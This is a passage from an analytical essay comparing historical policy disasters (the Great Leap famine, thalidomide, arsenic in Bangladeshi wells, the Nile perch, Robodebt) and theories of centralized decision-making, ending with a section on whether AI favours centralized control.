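Several of these marks are judgement calls. For instance, nobody had legal authority over the whole of Lake Victoria, but a few fisheries officers in effect decided for three territories. Scale was almost guaranteed to be present in all six cases, because an error has to reach many people before anyone calls it a catastrophe. The link between delay and severity is also partly automatic, since an error that lasts longer usually hurts more people. It is more useful to ask what would have happened without each condition.

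### Centralized authority

Without central control of grain, the Great Leap would have killed far fewer people. Farmers in the most productive provinces could have eaten more of their own harvest in the winter of 1959. This might have prevented more than the 32 to 43% of deaths that Meng and colleagues attribute to inflexible quotas, because the countryside as a whole still had enough food.

But a catastrophe could happen without centralized authority. The Bangladeshi families who bought wells decided separately and made correlated errors, which are errors that decision-makers have in common because they share a source, a method or a model.

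The lack of a central authority also made the Bangladeshi error harder to stop. UNICEF could end its own funding, but it could not switch off villagers' pumps, so testers had to visit about five million wells one at a time. In 1976, the American government suspended the swine flu vaccination within hours of one telephone call. Although a central authority can expose everyone to an error at once, its officials can end the exposure quickly if they want to.

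### Suppressed dissent and Turner's unread warnings

Silencing critics does little damage unless they have relevant knowledge. Peng Dehuai's warning about grain and David Mason's objection to averaging both came early enough to prevent most of the harm, if they had reached and persuaded the decision-makers. In Bangladesh in 1980, complete freedom of speech would have made no difference because nobody had tested the water.

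On Lake Victoria, Geoffrey Fryer and his colleagues might have persuaded officials to wait for results from Lake Kyoga, but only if they had received a fair hearing before the secret releases.

Barry Turner's *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) gives a broader account of why warnings fail. *Barry Turner* sets out Turner's sequence of stages, in which the incubation period ends when an incident exposes a gap in people's precautions. The disaster follows at once, and after the rescue an inquiry helps people revise their beliefs.

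Chris Ansell, in *Disaster Incubation*, repeats a summary of Turner's five reasons why people fail to use a warning:

- Nobody has the information.
- Somebody notes it but does not see how much it matters.
- Nobody puts the pieces together.
- Staff do not pass bad news up to senior managers.
- The information fits none of the categories people already use.

Of the conditions, only the failure to pass bad news upwards resembles suppressed dissent. It describes Robodebt well, and China even better. With thalidomide, though, nobody connected the cases because each hospital saw only a few of the injured babies. In Bangladesh, the standard water tests did not include arsenic, and the first Bangladeshi patients were seen at a clinic in another country.

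Turner also wrote about decoys, familiar problems that draw attention away from larger ones. The germs in Bangladesh's ponds were a decoy. They were a real danger, and the wells removed it, so the planners had good reason to think they had made the water safe. In East Africa, officials and scientists argued about tilapia and hardly considered the hundreds of other species that were about to disappear.

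Turner thought organizations coordinate partly by getting everyone to neglect the same things. This fits the early 1990s, when successive groundwater surveys left out arsenic. It also means a second opinion from the same profession may add very little.

Any list of missed warnings is made with hindsight, and Turner cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly for that reason. Ansell reports another objection, from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who finds Turner's account too mechanistic. Dekker thinks organizations drift away from safe practice as they adapt to competing demands. Drift fits these six cases less well than Turner's idea of incubation, because most of them began with a new policy or product rather than the slow decay of an old one.

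### Slow or distorted feedback

Thalidomide shows most clearly what faster feedback could have achieved. *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (Lenz and Knapp, 1962) reported that the drug's characteristic malformations affected 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg, or about one in 600. Phocomelia, the most typical of them, is normally so rare that the increase would have been noticeable without subtle statistics. Time's *Thalidomide on Trial* describes a graph that Widukind Lenz showed a German court in 1968, in which cases followed the drug's sales by eight months. If Hamburg had kept a register of birth defects, someone could probably have drawn the beginning of that graph in 1959 or 1960.

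Delay has two parts, the time until someone knows and the time until someone acts. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, recommends considering knowledge and control separately, and in these cases knowledge often did not lead promptly to control. Almost all of the thalidomide delay was due to ignorance, since Grünenthal withdrew the drug twelve days after Lenz telephoned. Most of the Robodebt delay came after newspapers had described the false debts. Bangladesh's delay, counted from the first known patients, was half ignorance and half inaction. In China, provincial officials knew of the famine long before the central government understood it.

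Faster detection would therefore have helped the victims of thalidomide and arsenic most. The government already had complaints from Robodebt's victims, so faster detection would have helped them little.

### Scale

Before 2015, Australian officers reviewed about 20,000 welfare files a year. At that pace, even if they had wrongly averaged the income of every person they reviewed, they would have affected fewer than 90,000 people by November 2019, whereas Robodebt affected about 433,000.

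Starting small helps most when the harm is common. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a trial needs a number of people roughly equal to three divided by the chance of harm. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* cites reports that a single 50-milligram tablet, taken between 20 and 36 days after fertilization, damages up to half of pregnancies. If the rate is one half, six exposed women would be enough. Such a trial would be unethical, but if the first few hundred prescriptions had gone to patients whose doctors kept records, the injuries would have been hard to miss.

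The swine flu vaccine paralysed about one person in 100,000, so the same rule gives 300,000 people. A single case among them would have looked like chance. Sencer and Millar conclude that some side effects come to light only when large numbers of people receive a drug or vaccine. They also cite a batch of polio vaccine made by the Cutter company that caused paralysis in 1955. Scale therefore reveals rare harms but only worsens common ones. Planners do not know in advance which kind they face, so they have good reason to expand in steps and look for harm at each one.

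### A rough calculation of harm

A simple formula shows how these conditions combine:

Total harm = people newly exposed per week × chance of harm × weeks until the stop + harm that continues afterwards

| | Swine flu vaccine | Thalidomide | Tube wells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly exposed per week | 4.1 million people | About 90 pregnancies | About 25,000 people |
| Chance of harm to each | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 2 | About 1 in 100 |
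| Weeks until the stop | 11 | About 215 | About 1,400 |
| Harm from these weeks | About 450 cases of paralysis | About 10,000 injured children | About 350,000 fatal cancers |
| Harm from later exposure | None | Small | Very large |

The thalidomide column estimates exposure from the number of injuries, because nobody knows how many women took the drug during the sensitive weeks of pregnancy. If 10,000 children were injured and the risk was one in two, about 20,000 women took it during those weeks over four years.

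The tube well column is much rougher. It assumes that the 35 million people who drank water above Bangladesh's arsenic limit started doing so at an even rate over the 27 years from 1972 to the start of national testing. The average person had therefore drunk it for thirteen or fourteen years, about a fifth of a lifetime. Nobody found arsenic in a Bangladeshi well during the first two decades of that period. Figures in Lokuge and colleagues (2004), *The Effect of Arsenic Mitigation Interventions on Disease Burden in Bangladesh*, imply that these people's water contained about 200 micrograms of arsenic per litre on average. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that drinking such water for a lifetime could cause fatal cancer in about 5 in 100 people, so a fifth of a lifetime gives a risk of about 1 in 100.

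The result could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more. It leaves out heart disease, which would raise it, and the recovery of people who later changed wells, which would lower it.

If officials had stopped all three after eleven weeks, thalidomide would have injured about 500 children at its average rate, but the actual number would have been far lower because sales began slowly. The wells would have reached about 275,000 people, but each would have drunk the water for only a few weeks, and the same assumptions give about twenty fatal cancers. The wells would then have done the least harm of the three, and they became by far the worst because people used them for so long.

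The formula also shows why the conditions multiply one another's effects. A product that harms one user in 100, reaches 1,000 new users a week and stays on sale for ten weeks harms 100 people. Doubling either the weekly number of new users or the time on sale raises the total to 200. Doubling both raises it to 400, rather than the 300 that adding the two increases would give. The Great Leap had all four conditions: scale and centralized authority, which raise the number of people exposed each week, and suppressed dissent and slow feedback, which increase the number of weeks.

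When a poison builds up in the body, delay adds to the harm in two ways, because more people start drinking the water and each of them drinks it for longer. If national testing had begun in 1987, when doctors in Calcutta had already seen Bangladeshi patients, and had ended the exposure, the delay would have been 15 years instead of 27. The total years of exposure before it ended, added up across everyone who drank the water, would have fallen by about 70%.

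Because these factors multiply, the total harm is small if any one of them is small. Frances Kelsey and her colleagues kept thalidomide's harm in the United States small by limiting how many people were exposed, even though they could not change how dangerous the drug was or how long German doctors took to trace the injuries.

The formula leaves out how the conditions affect one another. Mao's purges frightened officials into sending false reports, so suppressing dissent distorted feedback. Exposure also has a limit, because even a national campaign can reach no more than the whole population.

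### Irreversibility and Collingridge's dilemma

The first part of the formula hardly matters for the Nile perch, because nearly all the harm came after the releases stopped. If the perch had been unable to breed in the lake, they would have died out within a generation, and most of the species that disappeared would probably have survived.

David Collingridge examined this kind of problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that scholars cite this dilemma constantly but seldom discuss what he proposed to do about it.

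Collingridge wanted planners to judge decisions less by forecasts and more by how easily they could be corrected. He asked how long a mistake would take to find and fix, and how much the fix would cost. He distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units, high capital costs and special infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. When nobody could estimate the cost of correction, he preferred the option with low fixed costs.

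The perch fit his dilemma but show a weakness in his warning signs. Releasing live fish needs no infrastructure and costs almost nothing, so by most of his measures it would have looked like a flexible choice. His signs work for things people build, but for anything that can reproduce or spread by itself, it is better to ask whether it will stop when people stop supporting it.

The mistake with tube wells was hard to correct. Each well was small and cheap, but together they had replaced the ponds, and families who gave up their wells had to find other water, often with more germs in it.

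Collingridge's dilemma explains the other cases less well. Grünenthal could have withdrawn thalidomide almost as easily in its fourth year as in its first. Robodebt's flaw was foreseeable before the launch, and the government could have stopped sending the letters at any time. Robodebt continued because the people in charge did not want to admit the error. Collingridge called part of this dogmatism and thought it flourishes where nobody independent examines the experts' favourite commitments.

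He also thought that learning by trial and error requires several groups to share power, each with a veto. The three territories around Lake Victoria came close to that arrangement, but secret releases of perch bypassed it. Genus and Stirling criticise him for not explaining how to decide who counts as affected, or how weaker groups can make their veto effective. The perch case supports their criticism, since the scientists at Jinja had good arguments but no power over the officers.

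### Which check counters which condition

| Check | Condition it mainly counters | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Scale, irreversibility | Thalidomide in the United States | Nile perch, Robodebt |
| Post-release monitoring | Slow feedback | Swine flu vaccination | Thalidomide in West Germany, which kept no register |
| Courts | Centralized authority | Robodebt, after four years | The arsenic claim against British geologists |
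| Press | Suppressed dissent, distorted reports | Thalidomide's withdrawal | Robodebt in early 2017 |
| Places that chose differently | Centralized authority, slow feedback | New York City and swine flu | German doctors' comparison with America |

Prior approval is the only one of these checks that works against an irreversible act, because the others begin afterward. It depends on a reviewer who examines the original evidence, as Kelsey did and the Australian Cabinet committee did not. It is weak against harms that are too rare to show up in a trial or that nobody thinks to test for. For example, a regulator in Dhaka in 1972 who used the standard water tests would have approved the wells.

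Monitoring can catch some of the harms that approval misses if they appear quickly and somebody is willing to stop. When harm takes ten years to appear, measuring its cause works better than counting patients. In Bangladesh, testing the wells could have revealed the danger before anyone fell ill.

Courts can overrule an authority that ignores everyone else, and they can force it to hand over documents. But they are slow and act only if someone sues, and a government can try to avoid a ruling by conceding to a single plaintiff, as Australia's did. Newspapers are much faster but cannot compel anyone to act. Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide the day after a newspaper printed Lenz's suspicions, whereas Australian ministers responded to similar publicity by attacking the critics. The press also raises false alarms, as it did over the deaths in Pittsburgh.

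When some places decide differently from others, fewer people are exposed, and investigators can compare people who were exposed with people who were not, as they did with vaccinated and unvaccinated Americans in 1976. But investigators have to know who was exposed. If the German doctor H. Weicker had known that American pharmacies did not sell thalidomide, his comparison with America would have been some of his best evidence against the drug.

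## Does the pattern hold beyond these cases?

The six cases are famous because they went badly wrong or nearly did. The conditions they share may be just as common among programmes that went well. As an invented example, suppose governments ran 1,000 large programmes, of which 900 had slow feedback and ten ended in catastrophe. Even if slow feedback made no difference, about nine of the ten catastrophes would have had it. Testing whether slow feedback is dangerous would require comparing how often catastrophe occurred in the 900 programmes and in the other 100, but nobody keeps a register of the programmes that did no harm.

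People who looked only at successes have made the same mistake in reverse. NYU DRI's *Solving the mystery of the benevolent autocrat* points out that the countries with the worst economic growth were autocracies, as were nearly all of those with the fastest. Looking only at the fastest-growing countries made autocracy seem good for growth.

### The trouble with hindsight

Knowing an outcome also changes how people judge the events that led to it. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about the result. He told each of the other groups that a different outcome had occurred, and asked how likely that outcome would have seemed if they hadn't known. Readers who weren't told the result gave a British victory about one chance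 in three, while those told that the British had won gave it more than one in two. The outcome people were told also affected which facts in the account they considered important.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, students estimated the chances of various outcomes. When they later tried to recall those estimates, most overestimated the chances they had given to events they thought had happened.

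Peng Dehuai's letter and David Mason's objection to averaging stand out today because both men were right. Officials receive many warnings, and historians rarely collect the ones that proved wrong. Even Geoffrey Fryer, who was right that the Nile perch would devastate native fish, seems to have been wrong about how much fish the lake would yield. In 1976, nine states stopped vaccinating because of deaths in Pittsburgh that the vaccine had not caused. So it is unfair to ask why officials ignored a correct warning without also asking how they could have told it from the others.

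Comparisons within a case are less vulnerable to both problems. Meng and colleagues compared Chinese provinces that had the same government but lost different amounts of grain, and German doctors could count births before and after thalidomide's withdrawal. These comparisons are good evidence of what made a particular disaster worse, but they can't show how often the same conditions lead to disaster, which is why the successes matter.

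### Smallpox, a global plan that worked

The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1967, when the disease still killed perhaps two million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Officials in Geneva coordinated the worldwide programme, which had a single goal and used a vaccine that occasionally killed people. The historian Paul Greenough has described vaccinators in South Asia sometimes forcing their way into homes and holding people down.

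The first plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every affected country. In December 1966, William Foege, a doctor working in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine for that. He asked missionaries with radios to report any cases, and his team vaccinated the people around each patient. Smallpox disappeared from the area although fewer than half of the inhabitants had received the vaccine. The campaign's leaders then used his method, known as surveillance and containment, in other countries.

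In India, officials had reported very large numbers of smallpox vaccinations, yet the disease persisted. From late 1973, health workers searched villages for patients, showing people a picture of a child with smallpox. They found far more cases than local health offices had reported. India had its last case in 1975.

The searches let the campaign check official reports against evidence that local officials did not control, which China's leaders could not do in 1959. Smallpox was also easy to check for, because the rash was hard to mistake and usually appeared within about two weeks of infection, and no animal carried the disease undetected. If a containment team failed, it found out within weeks. Local staff were free to change their methods, partly because the WHO had no power to command governments and had to work through each country's own health service.

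Like the smallpox campaign, the WHO's earlier campaign against malaria aimed for worldwide eradication. It began in 1955 and relied mainly on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. Mosquitoes became resistant, and in 1969 the WHO gave up on reaching that goal in the near future. D. A. Henderson, who led the smallpox campaign, thought the malaria programme had followed its manual too rigidly and neglected research because its leaders believed they already had the tools they needed.

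Henderson's diagnosis is plausible, though he had a stake in it. Smallpox was also a much easier target, since one dose of a stable vaccine protected people for years. And the malaria campaign saved many lives even though it missed its goal, so rigid methods do not always end in catastrophe. Still, the smallpox campaign is a counterexample to the simplest reading of the six cases, that large, centrally coordinated plans are bound to end badly. Scale and central coordination did little damage where people learned of failures within weeks and could act on them.

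### Tanzania, and what Scott's critics say

Tanzania's forced villagization in the 1970s is the opposite kind of counterexample, because it had most of the dangerous conditions and failed without killing millions. Nyerere's government moved farmers against their will and ignored what they knew about their own land. A famine as severe as even the lowest estimate for China would have killed nearly 400,000 of Tanzania's roughly 15 million people, but nothing close to that happened.

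James Scott's explanation, which DeLong quotes, is that the Tanzanian state was fairly weak and the farmers were good at evading it. They ran away, stalled, smuggled, and grew and sold crops unofficially. Joining a village was officially compulsory, but many people partly refused, an option Chinese farmers in 1959 did not have.

When drought and disruption cut Tanzania's harvests from 1973 to 1975, the government imported large amounts of food and accepted aid, whereas China kept exporting grain during its famine. Unlike China, Tanzania also did not pull workers off the land to make steel. The comparison suggests that coerced resettlement was less deadly than taking fixed amounts of grain on the basis of false reports, which fits Meng and colleagues' findings. But the countries differed in so many ways that nobody can say how many lives any one difference saved.

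Tanzania is one of Scott's main examples, and his critics object to how he chose them. DeLong asks why *Seeing Like a State* opens with the German foresters who ruined their woods rather than the English farmers who, a century or so earlier, had used systematic experiments to find crop rotations that produced high yields year after year. The farmers' story would have shown formal knowledge succeeding because people tested it before relying on it. DeLong reads Scott as concluding that grand plans are almost always likely to fail. A collection of failures can't establish that, for the same reason the six cases can't.

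One of Scott's cases, the Soviet collectivization of farming, may not have been an attempt to help people. He cites high estimates of about 10 million deaths from it, but he also writes that collective farms served the state well as a means of taking grain and controlling the countryside. If Stalin mainly wanted those things, collectivization was a brutal policy that partly achieved its purpose, and we can learn little from it about sincere error.

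DeLong's largest disagreement concerns markets. Scott maintains that his lessons apply to standardization by large companies as much as to state planning, partly to distance himself from Friedrich Hayek. DeLong calls this "at best undemonstrated". He argues that people buy tasteless, machine-picked tomatoes because they are cheap, and that companies that try to turn skilled workers into automatons usually do badly and lose customers to competitors who value those skills. He also finds practical knowledge thriving in big companies, from the cashier's flick of the wrist at a supermarket scanner to the pilot's hours in a flight simulator.

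DeLong is right where customers can judge what they buy. His argument works less well for the Bangladeshi families, who bought most of their tube wells themselves, or the Germans who bought thalidomide over the counter. Competition didn't protect them, because they couldn't detect the danger. Scott could have used examples like these to make a good case against some markets.

### When a second approval helps

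One way around the problem of chosen cases is to work out in theory how a structure would affect errors in general. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984), an early version of an article published in 1986, compares two ways of arranging people who sometimes make mistakes. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if two screeners approve it in turn. In a "polyarchy", either screener can approve it alone, so a project that one rejects gets another chance.

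If each screener independently approves a given type of project with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*². The polyarchy rejects it only if both screeners do, so it accepts the project with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², or *p*(2 − *p*). Suppose each screener approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. The table shows the results for 100 good and 100 bad projects. Each accepted good project earns one unit, and the last two columns show the net gain if each accepted bad project loses one unit or five.

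| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Net gain, bad project loses 1 | Net gain, bad project loses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screener decides | 80 | 20 | 60 | −20 |
| Both must approve | 64 | 4 | 60 | 44 |
| Either can approve | 96 | 36 | 60 | −84 |

With equal stakes, the three rules tie only because the approval rates for good and bad projects happen to add up to 100%. Sah and Stiglitz show that when good and bad projects are equally common and equally large, the polyarchy does better if the two rates add up to less than 100%. If stricter screeners approved 60% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, the polyarchy would gain 65 units and the hierarchy 35.

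Sah and Stiglitz think the conditions that favour polyarchy are the more plausible ones. They are probably right about most business ideas, because a company that backs a bad product loses little beyond its investment. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, recalls that almost every large office-equipment company saw no market for photocopying. Xerox was an exception. Two journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing financial options, now one of the most famous in economics, before one of them reversed its decision. A rule that required every company or every journal to agree would have blocked both ideas.

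The last column is closer to the thalidomide case. When a bad project can do far more harm than a good one can do good, a second approval is worthwhile even though it blocks some good projects. The model can't settle the dispute over Sam Peltzman's criticism of American drug law, but it shows which numbers the two sides need to debate.

A "hierarchy" in this model gives two people a veto, so the word does not mean a dictatorship here. Mao in 1959 was closer to a single screener. He had subordinates at every level, but they added no protection because few people around him dared to refuse anything he had approved.

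The benefit also depends on the two screeners making their mistakes independently. If the second screener copies the first one's decision half the time, the hierarchy accepts 12% of bad projects instead of 4%. If the second always copies the first, the hierarchy accepts 20%, and the second screener adds nothing. The Australian Cabinet committee that approved Robodebt on the departments' own summary was a second screener of this kind.

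### One decision-maker or ten

Sah's 1991 article examines whether a society should leave its important decisions to a few people or spread them among many. He compares the decision-makers to investment managers. A family that gives all its money to one manager depends entirely on how well that manager does. If it instead splits the money equally among ten managers of similar quality who act independently, the average return is the same, but good and bad results partly cancel out.

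Suppose every decision-maker has a 10% chance of ruining whatever he or she controls.

| | One decision-maker | Ten independent decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share ruined | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that nothing is ruined | 90% | 35% |
| Chance that at least half is ruined | 10% | 0.16% |
| Chance that everything is ruined | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

Most of the time, the single decision-maker looks better than the ten. With one person deciding, nothing goes wrong 90% of the time, while at least one of the ten usually has a failure that critics can point to. A country could run for decades under one capable leader, and its people could conclude that the arrangement was safe.

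Sah did not claim that centralized societies do worse on average. They may gain from coordination, or choose their few leaders more carefully. But he thought these advantages were limited, because coordinating takes time, messages get distorted, and an exam that once selected good officials may later select people who have paid for coaching. He also argued that a wider spread of outcomes can lower the average in the long run, because a country that loses too much at once may be unable to recover, as when lenders refuse it credit and it has to abandon half-built projects. In the table, if losing half of everything makes recovery impossible, this happens about sixty times as often with one decision-maker as with ten.

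Two of the six cases show that ten decision-makers are safer than one only if their errors are independent and the harm from each error stays local. If all ten consult the same faulty manual, their errors are correlated, as those of Bangladesh's well buyers were, and the second column becomes the same as the first. Even when the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten makes the ruinous choice is 65%. If that choice is to release a fish that will fill the whole lake, a single cautious authority is much safer than ten acting independently.

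### Do autocracies vary more?

Sah offered no statistical test, but his idea implies that growth should vary more among countries where few people hold power. In *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, Almeida and Ferreira (2002) found that growth rates did vary more among autocracies than among democracies, and also varied more from year to year within autocracies. Both the best and the worst performers were more likely to be autocracies. Econlib's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth* reports that the variance was 4.5 times as large in dictatorships, so their growth rates were typically about twice as far from the average. The post describes the growth figures from Communist countries as doubtful, but adds that correcting them for hidden disasters would probably widen the gap.

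A later test, *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen, 2018), covered a much longer period. It compared average growth over whole decades in 184 countries, with data for some going back to 1789.

| Growth in income per person, per year | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Standard deviation (typical distance from the average) | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
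| Worst 5% of decades | −2.7% or lower | −0.5% or lower |

In their worst 5% of decades, autocracies lost about a quarter or more of their income per person, while democracies lost about 5% or more. Knutsen names China under the Great Leap as one of the extreme cases. The result is weaker when he compares each country only with itself over time. The difference in year-to-year swings is then too uncertain to distinguish from zero if countries are simply divided into democracies and autocracies, though it still appears with a finer scale of democracy. Some of the extra volatility must therefore come from other features of the countries that tend to be autocracies.

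Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, takes this objection much further. Autocracies tend to be poorer, fight more wars, depend more on exporting raw materials and keep worse statistics, all of which make growth figures more volatile. When he accounted for such differences, autocracy generally stopped predicting volatility. He also tested the popular explanation that autocracies get either very good or very bad leaders. If that were true, growth should differ a lot between leaders and be fairly steady under each one. Instead, growth varied far more within leaders' terms than between them.

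In 2005, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found some support for the popular view. They looked at leaders who died in office of natural causes or accidents, because the state of the economy is unlikely to have caused such deaths. Growth changed after the deaths of autocrats but not after those of democratic leaders. Easterly replies that the changes were too small and brief to explain the great successes. Easterly and Pennings later found in *Leader Value Added* that few individual leaders had a measurable effect on growth, and that autocrats were no more likely to have one than democrats.

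This evidence weakens the idea of good and bad autocrats more than it weakens Sah's argument about spreading risk. The ten decision-makers in the table were equally able. The single decision-maker was dangerous because one bad decision affected everyone, and the same leader can make a good decision one year and a terrible one a few years later.

The research also does not support the idea that autocracy risks disaster under some leaders in exchange for exceptional success under others. Rizio and Skali (2020) examined leaders from 1858 to 2010 and found that autocrats whose countries grew faster than average appeared only about as often as chance would produce them, while autocrats with unusually poor growth appeared more often than that. In *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025) looked beyond growth to things like health, education and the quality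 of public decisions. On their combined measure, which covers more than 100 countries since 1960, autocracies tended to do worse and did not have the long tail of excellent results that they have for growth.

How an autocracy is organized also matters. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) divided autocracies into those ruled by one person or a small clique and those with a functioning party or other institutions. Between 1961 and 2010, average yearly growth was 1.37% in the first group, 2.31% in the second and 2.4% in democracies. Over fifty years, an extra percentage point of growth a year leaves a country 64% richer. Growth varied more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies. Personal rule may produce poor results partly because subordinates are afraid to tell the ruler bad news, as in China in 1959, though the researchers found more direct evidence for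 low investment, poor public services and conflict.

These studies all measure national income, which is a poor guide to sincere errors. Thalidomide and arsenic barely affected growth, and many of the worst decades for growth came from war or from rulers who looted their countries. Autocracy is also a rough stand-in for centralized authority, since an elected government can impose one welfare rule on a whole country. Concentrated power likely does widen the range of outcomes, based on this research, but it is more doubtful that it does so for the reason Sah gave.

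### Elections, newspapers and famine

Famine offers a more direct test because it is one of the few catastrophes with a well-known claim about which countries avoid it. Amartya Sen argues that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with regular elections, opposition parties and a fairly free press. Reporters and opposition politicians spread news of hunger that local officials would rather hide, and rulers who could lose the next election have a reason to act on it.

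In Sen's view, a government can usually afford to act against a famine because famines rarely threaten more than a small part of the population. It can often prevent one by paying people to build roads or dig wells, which gives them money to buy food.

India is his main example. In 1943, under British rule, a famine in Bengal killed around three million people. Officials said little about it until *The Statesman*, a newspaper in Calcutta, printed photographs of the starving. India has had severe droughts since independence in 1947, but no famine on that scale. In the early 1970s, when harvests failed badly in the state of Maharashtra, the government employed millions of people on public works. China was also a very poor farming country in the 1950s, and it had neither a free press nor competitive elections when its famine began.

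China's later history undermines part of the comparison. The country has had no famine since 1961, although its press is still not free. Its leaders apparently learned enough from the disaster to leave more grain in the villages. So elections and a free press aren't necessary to prevent famine, but they may protect against a government that makes the mistake for the first time or refuses to admit it.

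Critics have also asked whether democracy is sufficient to prevent famine. They usually cite the Indian state of Bihar, where drought ruined the harvests of 1966 and 1967. India had a free press and held elections, yet the state's ruling party was slow to admit how bad things were. Officials declared a famine in parts of Bihar only in April 1967, after an election had brought the opposition to power. Large shipments of American wheat helped feed people. Sen regards Bihar as a famine that India averted. His critics reply that people did starve, and that foreign grain saved the country as much as its newspapers did. Deaths went largely unregistered, so the toll is uncertain, but it was clearly far below Bengal's. The election fits Sen's theory rather well, but whether Bihar as a whole refutes him depends mostly on how many deaths one requires before calling something a famine.

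Sudan is a harder case for Sen, because it had an elected government in 1988, when famine killed very large numbers of people in the south. But Sen's mechanism works only for people whose votes politicians are afraid of losing. Sudan was in a civil war, and most of the victims belonged to a population that the government was fighting and whose votes it did not need.

Statistical studies mostly support a weaker version of the claim. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess compared sixteen Indian states between 1958 and 1992. When harvests fell or floods struck, governments gave more relief in states where more people read newspapers and where elections were closer. All the states were democracies within India, so differences between India and China can't explain the result, though states with more readers may have differed in other ways. Comparing countries, Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer found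 in 2009 that famines killed fewer people in democracies but did not disappear. They argue that even an elected government may choose to do nothing if too few people are hungry to affect its hold on power.

Sen has also insisted that democracy does much less about ordinary hunger than about famine. With Jean Drèze, he compared death rates in the mid-1980s, when about 12 in every 1,000 Indians died each year and about 7 in every 1,000 Chinese. At China's rate, India would have had some 3.9 million fewer deaths a year. By this reckoning, poverty and poor health care killed as many Indians every eight years as China's famine had killed in total, on a middling estimate. China's one-party state, which had let villagers starve in 1960, had since brought basic health care to most villagers.

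This suggests that a free press catches some errors better than others. A famine is sudden and easy to photograph, and voters can tell whom to blame. Chronic malnutrition kills children one at a time, usually through an infection, and changes little from year to year, so someone would have to count the deaths before a reporter could write about them.

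## Would AI deployment centralize decisions and weaken dissent?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never know enough to run an economy well. AI weakens his argument, because it can collect and process much of what only local people used to know. It may also change who can object when the people at the centre are wrong.

### Hayek's argument about local knowledge

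In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that planners must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", who knows "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Hayek accepted that a committee of well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but these local facts change daily and disappear from statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location or quality.

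The man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices gave him enough information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. China's leaders in 1959 lacked both local knowledge and prices, because they had frightened the people on the spot into lying and closed the grain markets.

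### When control moves to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI removes two obstacles to central control. It turns local knowledge into records that headquarters can copy, and it lets headquarters process far more of them. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers of, say, two cafés in a chain. Whoever owns a café has more to gain from working to improve it, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the model to find which form of ownership gets the most useful effort out of everyone.

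Suppose a little extra effort by one manager is worth 1 when she works with headquarters and only her own café is involved. If headquarters directs both cafés together, the same effort is worth λ, where λ is at least 1. If she runs her café alone, it is worth α, where α is between 0 and 1.

The model pays each party what it adds to the business, averaged over every order in which the three could join:

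- In half of the orders, the manager joins before headquarters. She adds α if she owns her café and nothing if she doesn't.
- In a sixth of them, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. She adds 1 if she owns her café and λ if headquarters owns both.
- In the remaining third, she joins last, and ownership makes no difference.

Her incentive is therefore 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership and λ/6 under central ownership, so she works harder under central ownership when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always works harder when it owns the cafés, so centralization is better whenever this condition holds and can be better even when it doesn't. If α is 0.2, the condition requires joint direction to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%.

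In Hayek's world, where a manager's knowledge can't be transferred, the condition never applies. A café is useless to headquarters without its manager, so joint direction brings no gain and local ownership is always better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI removes this protection for local ownership by learning from sales data, transcripts and recordings of skilled people at work.

Headquarters must also be able to handle all that information. With *N* managers, of whom headquarters can deal with only *K*, the condition becomes λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). For 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, it gives these thresholds:

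| Cafés headquarters can handle | λ needed for centralization to win |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. An early example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain. In the 1980s it used a computer program at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to promote and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said they had "removed the decision-making process from the store level". In American retailing, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

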